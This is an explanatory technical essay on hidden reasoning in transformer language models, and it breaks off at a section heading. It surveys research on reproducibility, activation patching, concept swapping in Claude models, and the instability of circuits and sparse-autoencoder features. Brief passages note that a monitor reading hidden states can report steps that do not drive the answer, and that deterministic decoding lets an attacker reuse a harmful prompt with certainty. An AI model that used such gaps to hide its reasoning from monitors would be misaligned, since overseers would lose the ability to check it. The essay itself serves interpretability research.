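# Why the hidden reasoning of transformer language models is hard to reproduce, control and guarantee

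## What hidden reasoning is, and what it means to repeat, control or guarantee it

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Most current ones are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. Many questions depend on a fact they leave out. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, one must first identify the state as Texas. A model can write this step down ("Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin"), which researchers call explicit reasoning, or a chain of thought. It can also answer "Austin" directly. Any step through Texas then takes place in the numbers that the layers pass to one another, and this is called hidden or implicit reasoning.

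*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of reasoning as a process with two stages. The model produces a trace of intermediate steps from the question, then produces an answer from the question and the trace together. Reasoning is explicit when the model outputs the trace as text and implicit when it outputs only the answer. This definition doesn't settle whether a model that outputs "Austin" went through Texas, since it could have memorised the whole sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of an internal Texas step for this prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

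### From the question to one token

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt they used, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. If each word and the colon count as one token, the prompt has ten. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table of learned values. In Llama-3, an open model from Meta, each vector is 4,096 numbers long.

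These ten vectors go up through the layers. Each layer replaces the vector at every position with a new one, and the vector that a layer holds for one position is a hidden state. A layer does two kinds of work. Its feedforward part transforms each position's vector separately. Its attention part moves information between positions, and nothing else in the network does. For every position $t$, attention multiplies the incoming hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Leaving out a scaling constant:

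$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{s\le t} w_{t,s}\,v_s,\qquad w_{t,s}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r)}$$

The attention weights depend on the input, and *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes that this distinguishes attention from a fixed linear filter. The same network can therefore connect "is" to "Dallas" in one prompt and to some other word in the next. Because of the condition $s\le t$, the hidden states of the token "state", which comes before "Dallas", contain nothing about Dallas in any layer. Anything the network computes about Texas must therefore be stored at the position of "Dallas" or "is".

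At the top of the stack, one more learned matrix turns the last position's hidden state into logits, one raw score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which the user sets. In a made-up example where only three tokens matter, "Austin" has a logit of 6, "Dallas" 3 and "Houston" 2. At $\tau=1$ their probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. At $\tau=2$ they flatten to 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. The computation from token numbers to logits is one forward pass. A separate piece of code, the decoder, then picks a token, either by drawing at random from these probabilities or by always picking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero.

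To continue the text, the decoder appends the chosen token and the network runs again. Later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same. The server stores them in the KV cache and computes new ones only for the new token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the cache as an internal state in the sense of systems theory, meaning that it holds everything about the past that the next step needs. A small test in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) is consistent with this. Six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters each generated 30 tokens greedily, once with the cache and once with full recomputation at every step. Each model produced the same tokens both ways, and recomputation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

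### Answering at once and writing the steps out

A model that answers immediately has to get from Dallas to Austin in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If it writes out the steps, the decoder outputs the token "Texas", which becomes an ordinary input to later passes. The model then gets one pass for each token it writes.

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between written and latent reasoning to one operation, decoding. In a written chain, each step transforms the current state and then decodes the result to a token. Models that reason in continuous vectors skip the decoding and feed the vector itself into the next step. The survey estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 40,960. The larger figure is a capacity and doesn't measure how much a model uses,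 but it gives an idea of how much a written step can leave out.

A written chain of thought therefore shows only part of the reasoning. Each token is produced by a forward pass whose internal computation remains hidden. But a person can read the written word "Texas", check it and replace it if it is wrong.

### Where variation can enter

The forward pass of an ordinary transformer involves no random draw, although people often describe language models as random, and Li and colleagues write even the hidden trace as a random draw from the model. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states as a lemma that, for a fixed model with a deterministic forward pass, the keys and values at a position are a deterministic function of the tokens up to that position. The proof assumes only that nothing in the network is random at the time of use. The usual source of such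 randomness is dropout, which switches off units at random during training, but standard practice is to turn it off afterwards. The cache of these keys and values is therefore a re-encoding of the tokens and contains no information beyond what is in them.

The lemma treats arithmetic as exact or at least fixed. To cover real machines, one can write the hidden states $H_t$ after $t$ tokens as

$$H_t=F_\theta(x_{1:t},\,c,\,\varepsilon)$$

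where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_{1:t}$ for the tokens so far, $c$ for the way the machine carries out the arithmetic, and $\varepsilon$ for any noise that a designer has put in. With the weights and the prompt fixed, only three things can make $H_t$ differ between two runs.

In the Dallas example, a model that answers at once has the same hidden states at temperature zero and at temperature two when it produces the first answer token, because temperature acts on the logits after all the layers have finished. The draw affects only which word comes out. When a model writes out its steps, however, each sampled token becomes input to later passes. If the decoder happens to draw "Oklahoma" where "Texas" was more likely, every later pass works with "Oklahoma".

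A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests influences the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains that the server's forward pass gives exactly the same numbers when the set of simultaneous requests is exactly the same. A user who repeats a prompt can still see variation because the other users' requests may have changed. In an experiment described in the same post, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero on a large Qwen model gave 80 different texts. With batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level routines whose results do not depend on how many requests run together, all 1,000 were identical.

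A designer can also add noise. Zhu and colleagues describe text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage repeatedly using an update rule that includes a noise term. Ordinary transformers have no such term. Both added noise and sampled tokens can be reproduced if they come from a pseudo-random generator and someone records its state, so two of the three sources of randomness can be made repeatable.

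Answers can also change for a familiar reason that is not on this list. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. The replacement has a different $\theta$, so the user is comparing two different functions.

### Five things "reproducible" can mean

Whether a run has been reproduced depends on what has to match. Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical bits, stable distributions and stable meaning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar scheme for engineers, with an acceptance test for each level. Hidden reasoning needs finer levels, because two runs can produce the same output through different internal computations. For each level, the right-hand column of the table gives a made-up Dallas example in which two runs meet that level without being bit-for-bit identical.

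| Level | What has to agree | Agreement without identical bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise | Every number, including all hidden states and logits | Impossible by definition |
| Same tokens | The sequence of output tokens | "Austin" has a logit of 6.000 in one run and 6.001 in the other; greedy decoding picks it both times |
| Same distribution | The frequencies of outcomes over many runs | Two sets of 1,000 sampled runs each give "Austin" about 936 times, but run 17 says "Austin" in one set and "Houston" in the other |
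| Same answer | The final answer, whatever the wording | One run outputs "Austin", the other "Dallas is in Texas, so Austin" |
| Same mechanism | The intermediate steps that cause the answer | Both runs go through Texas, with hidden states that differ in the last digit |

If two runs are bitwise identical, they have the same tokens, answer and mechanism. Their identity doesn't reveal the distribution of possible runs, because replaying a sampled run from its recorded seed a thousand times still gives only one draw from that distribution.

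Terms in this area can be misleading. Verma's "bitwise replay", for example, requires only identical tokens or output bytes, which is the second row of the table. *BlockLock* (2026), a study of how neighbouring requests affect a result, measures agreement in tokens and in logits separately. It runs each target prompt ten times among different companion prompts and compares all 45 pairs of token sequences. It also records the raw bit patterns of the 20 highest logits at every step and, for part of the experiment, a fingerprint of the full set of logits. If the text matched but the fingerprints differed, the runs would have produced the same tokens from different logits.

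Verma's test of prefix caching, a feature that reuses stored keys and values when several requests begin with the same text, shows how much the levels can differ in practice. Verma ran three models greedily with the feature on and off, on five sets of 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. On average, the text differed for 34 to 47% of the problems, depending on the model, while mean accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Between 1.1 and 2.0% of the answers went from right to wrong and a similar or larger share went from wrong to right, so a stable score does not guarantee stable answers. The result also limits what one can conclude from the six small models above, whose output was the same with and without a cache, but whose runs stopped at 30 tokens. Verma's test did not isolate the cause of the differences, and the serving engine it used may change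 more than the cache when the feature is on.

Sameness of mechanism is the hardest level to check. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues found both the route through Texas and a more direct shortcut to "Austin". Two versions of a model, or one model given two wordings of the question, could rely on these routes to different degrees and still give the same answer every time. Testing outputs alone would not show which route produced the answer. The team's method for tracing such routes gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

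### Repeating, controlling and guaranteeing

Hidden reasoning is reproducible on a given input if the same prompt under the same conditions gives the same result. It is controllable if an outside change to the hidden states can bring about a chosen target, such as having the model work with California in place of Texas. A guarantee is a claim that some property holds for every input in a class, including those nobody has tried, or for all but a stated fraction of them with a stated confidence.

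Lindsey and colleagues controlled the model's answer to the Dallas prompt by changing its internal features (learned units of activity that often match a recognisable concept). When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model output "Sacramento". Some other replacements, notably those where the substitute was not a US state, worked only when the researchers intervened more strongly. Control therefore comes in degrees, and success with one substitute on one prompt does not show that other substitutes or prompts will work.

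None of the three properties implies the others. A steered model that samples its output may output "Sacramento" nine times in ten, so it is largely controlled but not exactly repeatable. A decoder can guarantee that the output is a state capital by setting the probability of every token outside a list of 50 state capitals to zero. This does not ensure that the capital is the right one, and it does not change the hidden steps.

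In practice, the most important confusion is between repeating and guaranteeing. A cryptographic hash function is an extreme example. It gives the same output for the same file on every machine, but nobody knows how to predict its output for an altered file without computing it. Language models respond much more smoothly to changes in input, but the same logic applies. If a model answers "Austin" for Dallas a million times, with identical bits, we have learned nothing about how it will answer for Lubbock, or when the same question is worded differently. Joshi and colleagues report that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts had a substantial probability of failure once the prompts were paraphrased or reordered.

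They take this as a reason not to make bitwise determinism the default aim, and they add that determinism lets an attacker who has found a harmful prompt reuse it with certainty. Thinking Machines Lab instead treats the variation as a defect to fix. The disagreement seems smaller than it sounds, since a developer who can replay a failure exactly can also draw a thousand samples to estimate how often failures occur. Neither practice guarantees the model's behavior. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten tokens, too many to run, so a guarantee about all of them needs a proof about the function itself. A random sample can support a weaker guarantee, with a stated confidence, and only for inputs from the same source as the sample.

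## How intermediate steps are computed inside the layers

Researchers call the Dallas question a two-hop question because it takes two lookups, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They call Texas, the entity in the middle, the bridge entity. When a model answers immediately, Texas has to be available before the layers that retrieve its capital.

### Why a result can arrive too late

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) starts from earlier evidence that a transformer stores a fact mostly in the feedforward parts of a few neighbouring layers. If layer 10 of a 32-layer model holds the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and layer 20 holds the capital of Texas, then layer 10 adds Texas to the hidden state and layer 20 uses it to look up Austin. If the two facts are stored in the opposite order, the second lookup fails, because Texas first appears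 at layer 20, after the computation has passed the layer that holds the capital.

Adding words to the prompt doesn't give the model more layers to use an intermediate result such as "Texas". Attention in layer 21 reads what layer 20 computed at the same position and earlier ones, so a result that first appears at layer 20 is available only from layer 21 upwards, however many tokens follow. All 32 layers can work on "Texas" only if the model writes it out, because the written word then enters at the first layer as input.

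Balesni and colleagues derive a prediction from this. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts in a question would be in the right order about half the time. A model with no other difficulty should then answer at least 50% of two-hop questions correctly, and more if it stores some facts in several places. A much lower score would need another explanation, and a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues offers a possible one. As Balesni and colleagues summarise it, models often identified the bridge entity correctly, but later layers did not use it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops line up so neatly with successive layers.

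### How researchers look for the hidden step

The simplest method is to read the hidden states. The logit lens takes the hidden state at a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally produces the logits after the final layer. If "Texas" gets a high score at layer 12, the layer probably represents Texas. A probe reads the hidden state with a direction or a small classifier that researchers fit to detect specific information. Both methods can find information in the hidden state, but neither shows that the model uses it.

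Activation patching tests for use. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, describe it as three forward passes. The clean run processes the original prompt, and the corrupted run processes a prompt with a small change, such as Oakland in place of Dallas. In the patched run the model gets the original prompt again, but the researchers overwrite a chosen hidden state with the one from the corrupted run. They then measure how far the logit of the correct answer $r$ falls:

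$$\text{patching effect}=\frac{\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}(r)-\text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(r)}{\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}(r)}$$

If "Austin" has a logit of 6 in the clean run and 1.5 in the patched run, the effect is 0.75. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the relevant information is located.

Patching a whole hidden state transfers everything that differs between the two prompts, including the name of the city. To test whether the bridge entity itself matters, researchers swap only that concept and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California.

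### Facts that a model has never seen together

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues dropped questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training, to rule out memorised answers. But large training corpora are difficult to search, and Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts.

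They made up 693 pairs of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". To teach the models to answer two-hop questions, the training data for 450 pairs included the single facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the single facts in training and were tested on the two-hop questions. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the resulting 68,580 question-answer pairs, which included 30 wordings of each question.

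All four models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was at chance level. The team could also check probabilities in the two open models and found no partial success there, since both assigned the correct answers no higher probability than answers shuffled at random between questions.

To test whether the order of the layers caused the failure, the researchers trained the first fact of each pair only into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 and the second only into layers 12 to 24. The model still failed to combine the facts. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity, which links the two facts, at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the questions it trained on, but not for new ones.

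They suspect a mismatch between how the model represents an entity as an output and as an input. When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce a hidden state that makes "Hay" the next token. When it learns where Hay was born, the lookup starts from "Hay" as an input token. Nothing in training makes these two representations of Hay similar, so the second lookup may fail on the output of the first. Writing out the intermediate step avoids this problem, because the decoder converts the output representation into an ordinary input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports, consistent with this account, that models that know both facts generalise only when the second hop stays within the training distribution. It proposes looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, to align the representations at different depths.

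The results were better when the invented facts appeared together. Without written steps, Llama 3 8B scored above zero if each pair of facts shared a training document, or if the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs. The shared-document result is hard to interpret, though, because the model could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing without going through Hay.

The most convincing success came from mixing an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked for the language's release year or creator. No training text could have linked her to the creator of Scala. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly,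 so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it recalled both. This proves that hidden two-hop reasoning exists, but it was unreliable in this model. The researchers cannot explain why one real fact makes so much difference.

A model's ability to combine facts seems to depend more on what it sees in training than on whether it knows the facts. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) cites several studies which found that models need training examples of multi-hop questions and struggle to combine facts from different paragraphs of the training text. General training at a moderate scale doesn't teach this skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on what it describes as arguably the simplest two-hop question. The facts are in the prompt, and the model has to follow a link from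 one person to another and retrieve a birth year. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. All the other models stayed within five percentage points of guessing even without the extra text.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Lin and colleagues studied longer chains, using arithmetic to avoid the influence of memorised facts. A typical problem is "a=6+2, b=a-3, c=4+b", followed by a request for c. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so that every number fits in one token. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch to immediately answer problems of one to five steps.

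When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model learned to work through them. It solved every problem of up to five steps, and it also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never seen problems that long. Patching showed that the influence of an early number moved to later positions and higher layers with each step of the problem. To find out what moved, the researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations but kept the intermediate result the same, for example by replacing 10+5 with 5+10. Patching then had little effect beyond the second step, but the effect remained when the intermediate result changed too. The hidden states after the second step therefore contained the intermediate result rather than the numbers used to compute it.

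The results changed when the team shuffled the equations. Accuracy with the equations in forward order fell from 100% on two-step problems to 43% on five-step ones. The model did well when variables were added or had a number subtracted from them, but badly when a variable was subtracted, as in "b=3-a". On five-step problems, it was right 92% of the time with no such equation, 20% with one and 4% with two.

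In the example above, a model can get c by chaining the numbers with their signs, 6+2-3+4=9, without working out b. With "b=3-a", the correct value of c is -1, or 22 modulo 23, but the same chaining still gives 9. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model had learned this shortcut. A quarter of the steps in the training data subtracted a variable, so a lack of examples does not explain the shortcut.

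Large models from 2024 had the same weakness. When GPT-4o answered three-step problems directly at temperature zero, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% if both later equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such equations, so the number of steps cannot explain the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got much worse. The result may not hold for current models.

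The paper's title somewhat overstates the evidence by calling both strategies shortcuts. The model trained on ordered equations computed each intermediate result, though it never had to learn how to find the next equation. The model trained on shuffled equations skipped the intermediate results altogether. Both would pass a test of repeatability, since a shortcut runs the same way every time, and both would look competent on problems that suited them. The difference appears only when the form of the problem changes.

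### Swapping the intermediate concept in Claude

The clearest evidence about more capable models comes from a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which refines the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that a concept looks the same in a middle layer as at the top, which is often false in early layers. The J-lens measures the relationship. For layer $\ell$, the researchers compute how a small change in the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ shifts the final hidden states at that position and all later ones $t'$, and average the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

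$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. High scores go to words that this hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later. Each token also gets its own direction $v$ in each layer, and this makes it possible to exchange two concepts. For a source $s$ and a target $t$, the researchers put the two directions in a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$, read off the coordinates $c=V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse), and swap them:

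$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

Here $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Everything in the hidden state outside these two directions stays as it was.

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts with randomly chosen substitutes, such swaps produced the substitute's answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

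The "spider" direction might simply contain some of the answer "8". To check this, the team swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer itself at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, as expected if the model finds the animal first and then the number of legs. This supports the order of operations that the two-layer account assumes, at least on these prompts.

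Opus 4.5 also managed a calculation with two hidden intermediate results. Asked for (4+17)×2+7, it answered 49. In the lens ranking, 21 reached the top first, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. Patching confirmed that these were the depths that mattered. However, the expression runs from left to right, an arrangement that even Lin and colleagues' small GPT-2 learned to handle step by step, so the result does not show how Opus would handle shuffled equations.

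Without any intervention, Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the 50 two-hop prompts correctly, whereas Llama 3 8B reached 20% on half-invented facts. Accuracy on real-world facts can come from memory, so Balesni and colleagues were cautious about signs in their data that the gap between direct and written-out answers narrows in larger models. The swaps provide evidence against memorisation that accuracy alone cannot, because a model that had memorised the whole sentence would not be expected to follow the substitute. But the two studies used different facts as well as different models, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to scale.

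The study takes its name from global workspace theory in neuroscience, the idea that the brain puts selected information in a shared space that many other processes can read. The comparison is based partly on a test of whether the same swap works for different questions. For example, the researchers swapped France for China in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and got the answer for China each time. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, this kind of swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in directions that the lens misses, and the researchers can't tell which from this experiment.

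Only a small part of the hidden state seems to be involved in the intermediate step. For 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part made up of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part fixed.

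A further experiment shows that a concept can be readable in the hidden states without affecting the model's output. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, and the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task was. When they swapped that concept for "French", the model answered "French" when asked to name the language and Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A monitor that reads hidden states could therefore report a step that plays no part in the answer.

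The team also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a wide band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on two-hop questions but barely dropped on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification. On GSM8K, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, as one would expect if a written step can replace a hidden one.

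In 30% of the trials on the two larger models, the swap did not produce the intended answer. Either the model reached its answer by another route, like the direct shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found alongside the Texas route, or the lens captured the concept only partly. The researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. Outsiders can't repeat the work on Claude because its weights are not public, but the blog post *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

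### Whether two analyses find the same mechanism

Swapping a concept tests a step that researchers already have in mind. A more ambitious aim is to find the whole mechanism, usually as a circuit, a small set of the network's internal connections that is supposed to produce a behaviour. To find one, researchers score every connection by a form of patching, average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the connections that score highest. The resulting circuit is an estimate, and another sample of prompts may give a different one even when the forward pass being explained is identical to the last bit each time.

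Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits differ, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks, including completing a year with a later one. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also measured each circuit's error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

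| What varied between analyses | Mean overlap (Jaccard) | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same set, with repetition | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same general source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 20 connections each with an overlap of 0.561 share about 14 connections. The authors tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 under redrawn prompts for calling a circuit stable, and the average here is well below that.

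The choice of settings can matter even more. On the year task with the instruction-tuned Llama, one configuration gave a circuit of 10 connections and another a circuit of 28. Their overlap was 0.086, which implies three shared connections, yet their errors were nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.19. The lowest overlap in that comparison, 0.071, is weaker evidence because it comes from a task where the circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts and so explained little.

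Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. Fast approximations, which almost everyone uses on larger models, often pushed it above the mean. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) present a better approximation that substantially reduces the variation due to redrawn prompts. It does not remove the variation due to rewording, which they attribute to prompts with different templates tending to activate different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that circuits from variants of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit from one variant can work badly on another. It recommends grouping prompts by mechanism before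 looking for circuits.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes structurally distinct circuits that implement the same computation. This suggests that two analyses could disagree about the connections while agreeing about the steps, in which case counting shared connections is too strict a test. Better statistics will not always settle which analysis is right, because several explanations may fit even with unlimited data, a problem called non-identifiability. The same paper cites an earlier study in which Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for some toy networks and found that several different circuits, and several interpretations of them, met the usual criteria. Méloux and colleagues add that the kind of instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since noise could also be responsible. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes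 stability guarantees for circuits, but a stable circuit need not be the only one that fits.

### Whether two analyses find the same concepts

The same problem arises with the units that researchers use to describe hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list, and to reconstruct the hidden state from them. Many of the features correspond to something recognisable, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency. Some researchers hoped the list would be an inventory of the concepts a model really uses.

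Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether autoencoders learn the same features when trained on the same data in the same order, with only the random seed for their initial weights changed. They paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its directions for reading and writing both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. The autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a feature's interpretability doesn't indicate that another training run would find it.

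The figures depend on the method and the amount of training data. Autoencoders with an older design agreed more, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders had found over 90% agreement. Longer training also increased agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the model Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that training another autoencoder would produce the same features.

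Autoencoder features that change with the seed may be less of a problem than they seem. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that these features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that do reproduce. A claim about such a subspace could therefore be reproducible even if a claim about a single feature in it is not.

The J-lens avoids the problem of seeds because the researchers calculate it directly from the model's weights and a sample of text. They report that their main results hold when they vary the number of prompts. However, the list of concepts is fixed in advance, with one direction for each token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own in the basic version. The vocabulary also has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so the same hidden state can be written as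 a combination of J-lens directions in many ways.

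## How sampling from token probabilities splits one prompt into many lines of reasoning

A sampling decoder has to pick a token at random in proportion to the softmax probabilities. One way to do this keeps the randomness apart from everything the model computes. The decoder draws a random number $g_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit divided by the temperature, and picks the highest total:

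$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{\tau}+g_i\right),\qquad g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, so $g_i$ has a Gumbel distribution. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) restates the standard theorem that this procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, works this way.

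In the Dallas example, "Austin" had a logit of 6, "Dallas" 3 and "Houston" 2. Suppose the noise for the three tokens is 0.2, 1.1 and 4.5. At $\tau=1$ the totals are 6.2, 4.1 and 6.5, so the decoder outputs "Houston". At $\tau=0.5$, with the same noise, the totals are 12.2, 7.1 and 8.5, so it outputs "Austin". Dividing the logits by a lower temperature widens the gaps between them, while the noise stays the same size. When the temperature is close to zero, the noise no longer matters and decoding is greedy.

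### What a seed fixes

The numbers $u_i$ come from a pseudo-random generator, which computes a long sequence from one starting value, the seed. The same seed gives the same noise. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that once the noise is fixed, the model and the prompt determine the whole text.

This holds only if the logits also repeat. In the example at $\tau=1$, "Houston" won by 0.3. If the logit of "Austin" were 6.31 in a second run, "Austin" would win with exactly the same noise. Rounding errors are usually far smaller than that, but they can change which token wins when two totals are almost equal. After the first different token, the model's input differs, so the later logits differ too and using the same seed no longer makes the runs match. Each token must also receive the same noise in both runs. If a server drew the noise for several users from one generator, another user's request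 could shift the sequence.

Providers are therefore careful about what they promise. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a fingerprint of the system's configuration, and that OpenAI described the results only as "mostly consistent".

### Different texts, stable frequencies

Without a shared seed, two runs soon separate. Suppose both reach a fork, a position where different tokens lead to different reasoning or answers, and the two branches have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Both runs take the first branch with probability 0.36 and the second with probability 0.16, so they agree with probability 0.52. If there are 20 such forks, independent of one another, the runs agree at all of them with probability

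$$0.52^{20}\approx 0.000002$$

or about once in 480,000 pairs. Even the single most probable route, which takes the 0.6 branch every time, turns up in only one run in 27,000. Greedy decoding would produce it every time.

The answers can be much more stable than the texts, since many routes may end in the same place. If each run gives a certain answer with probability $p$, the share of that answer among $n$ independent runs has a standard error of

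$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.7$ this is 4.6 percentage points with 100 runs and 1.4 with 1,000. Two laboratories that each draw 1,000 runs would normally report shares within about four points of each other, even if their two sets of runs had no text in common. The formula applies to repeated draws from one model with one prompt and fixed settings.

### Where the forks are

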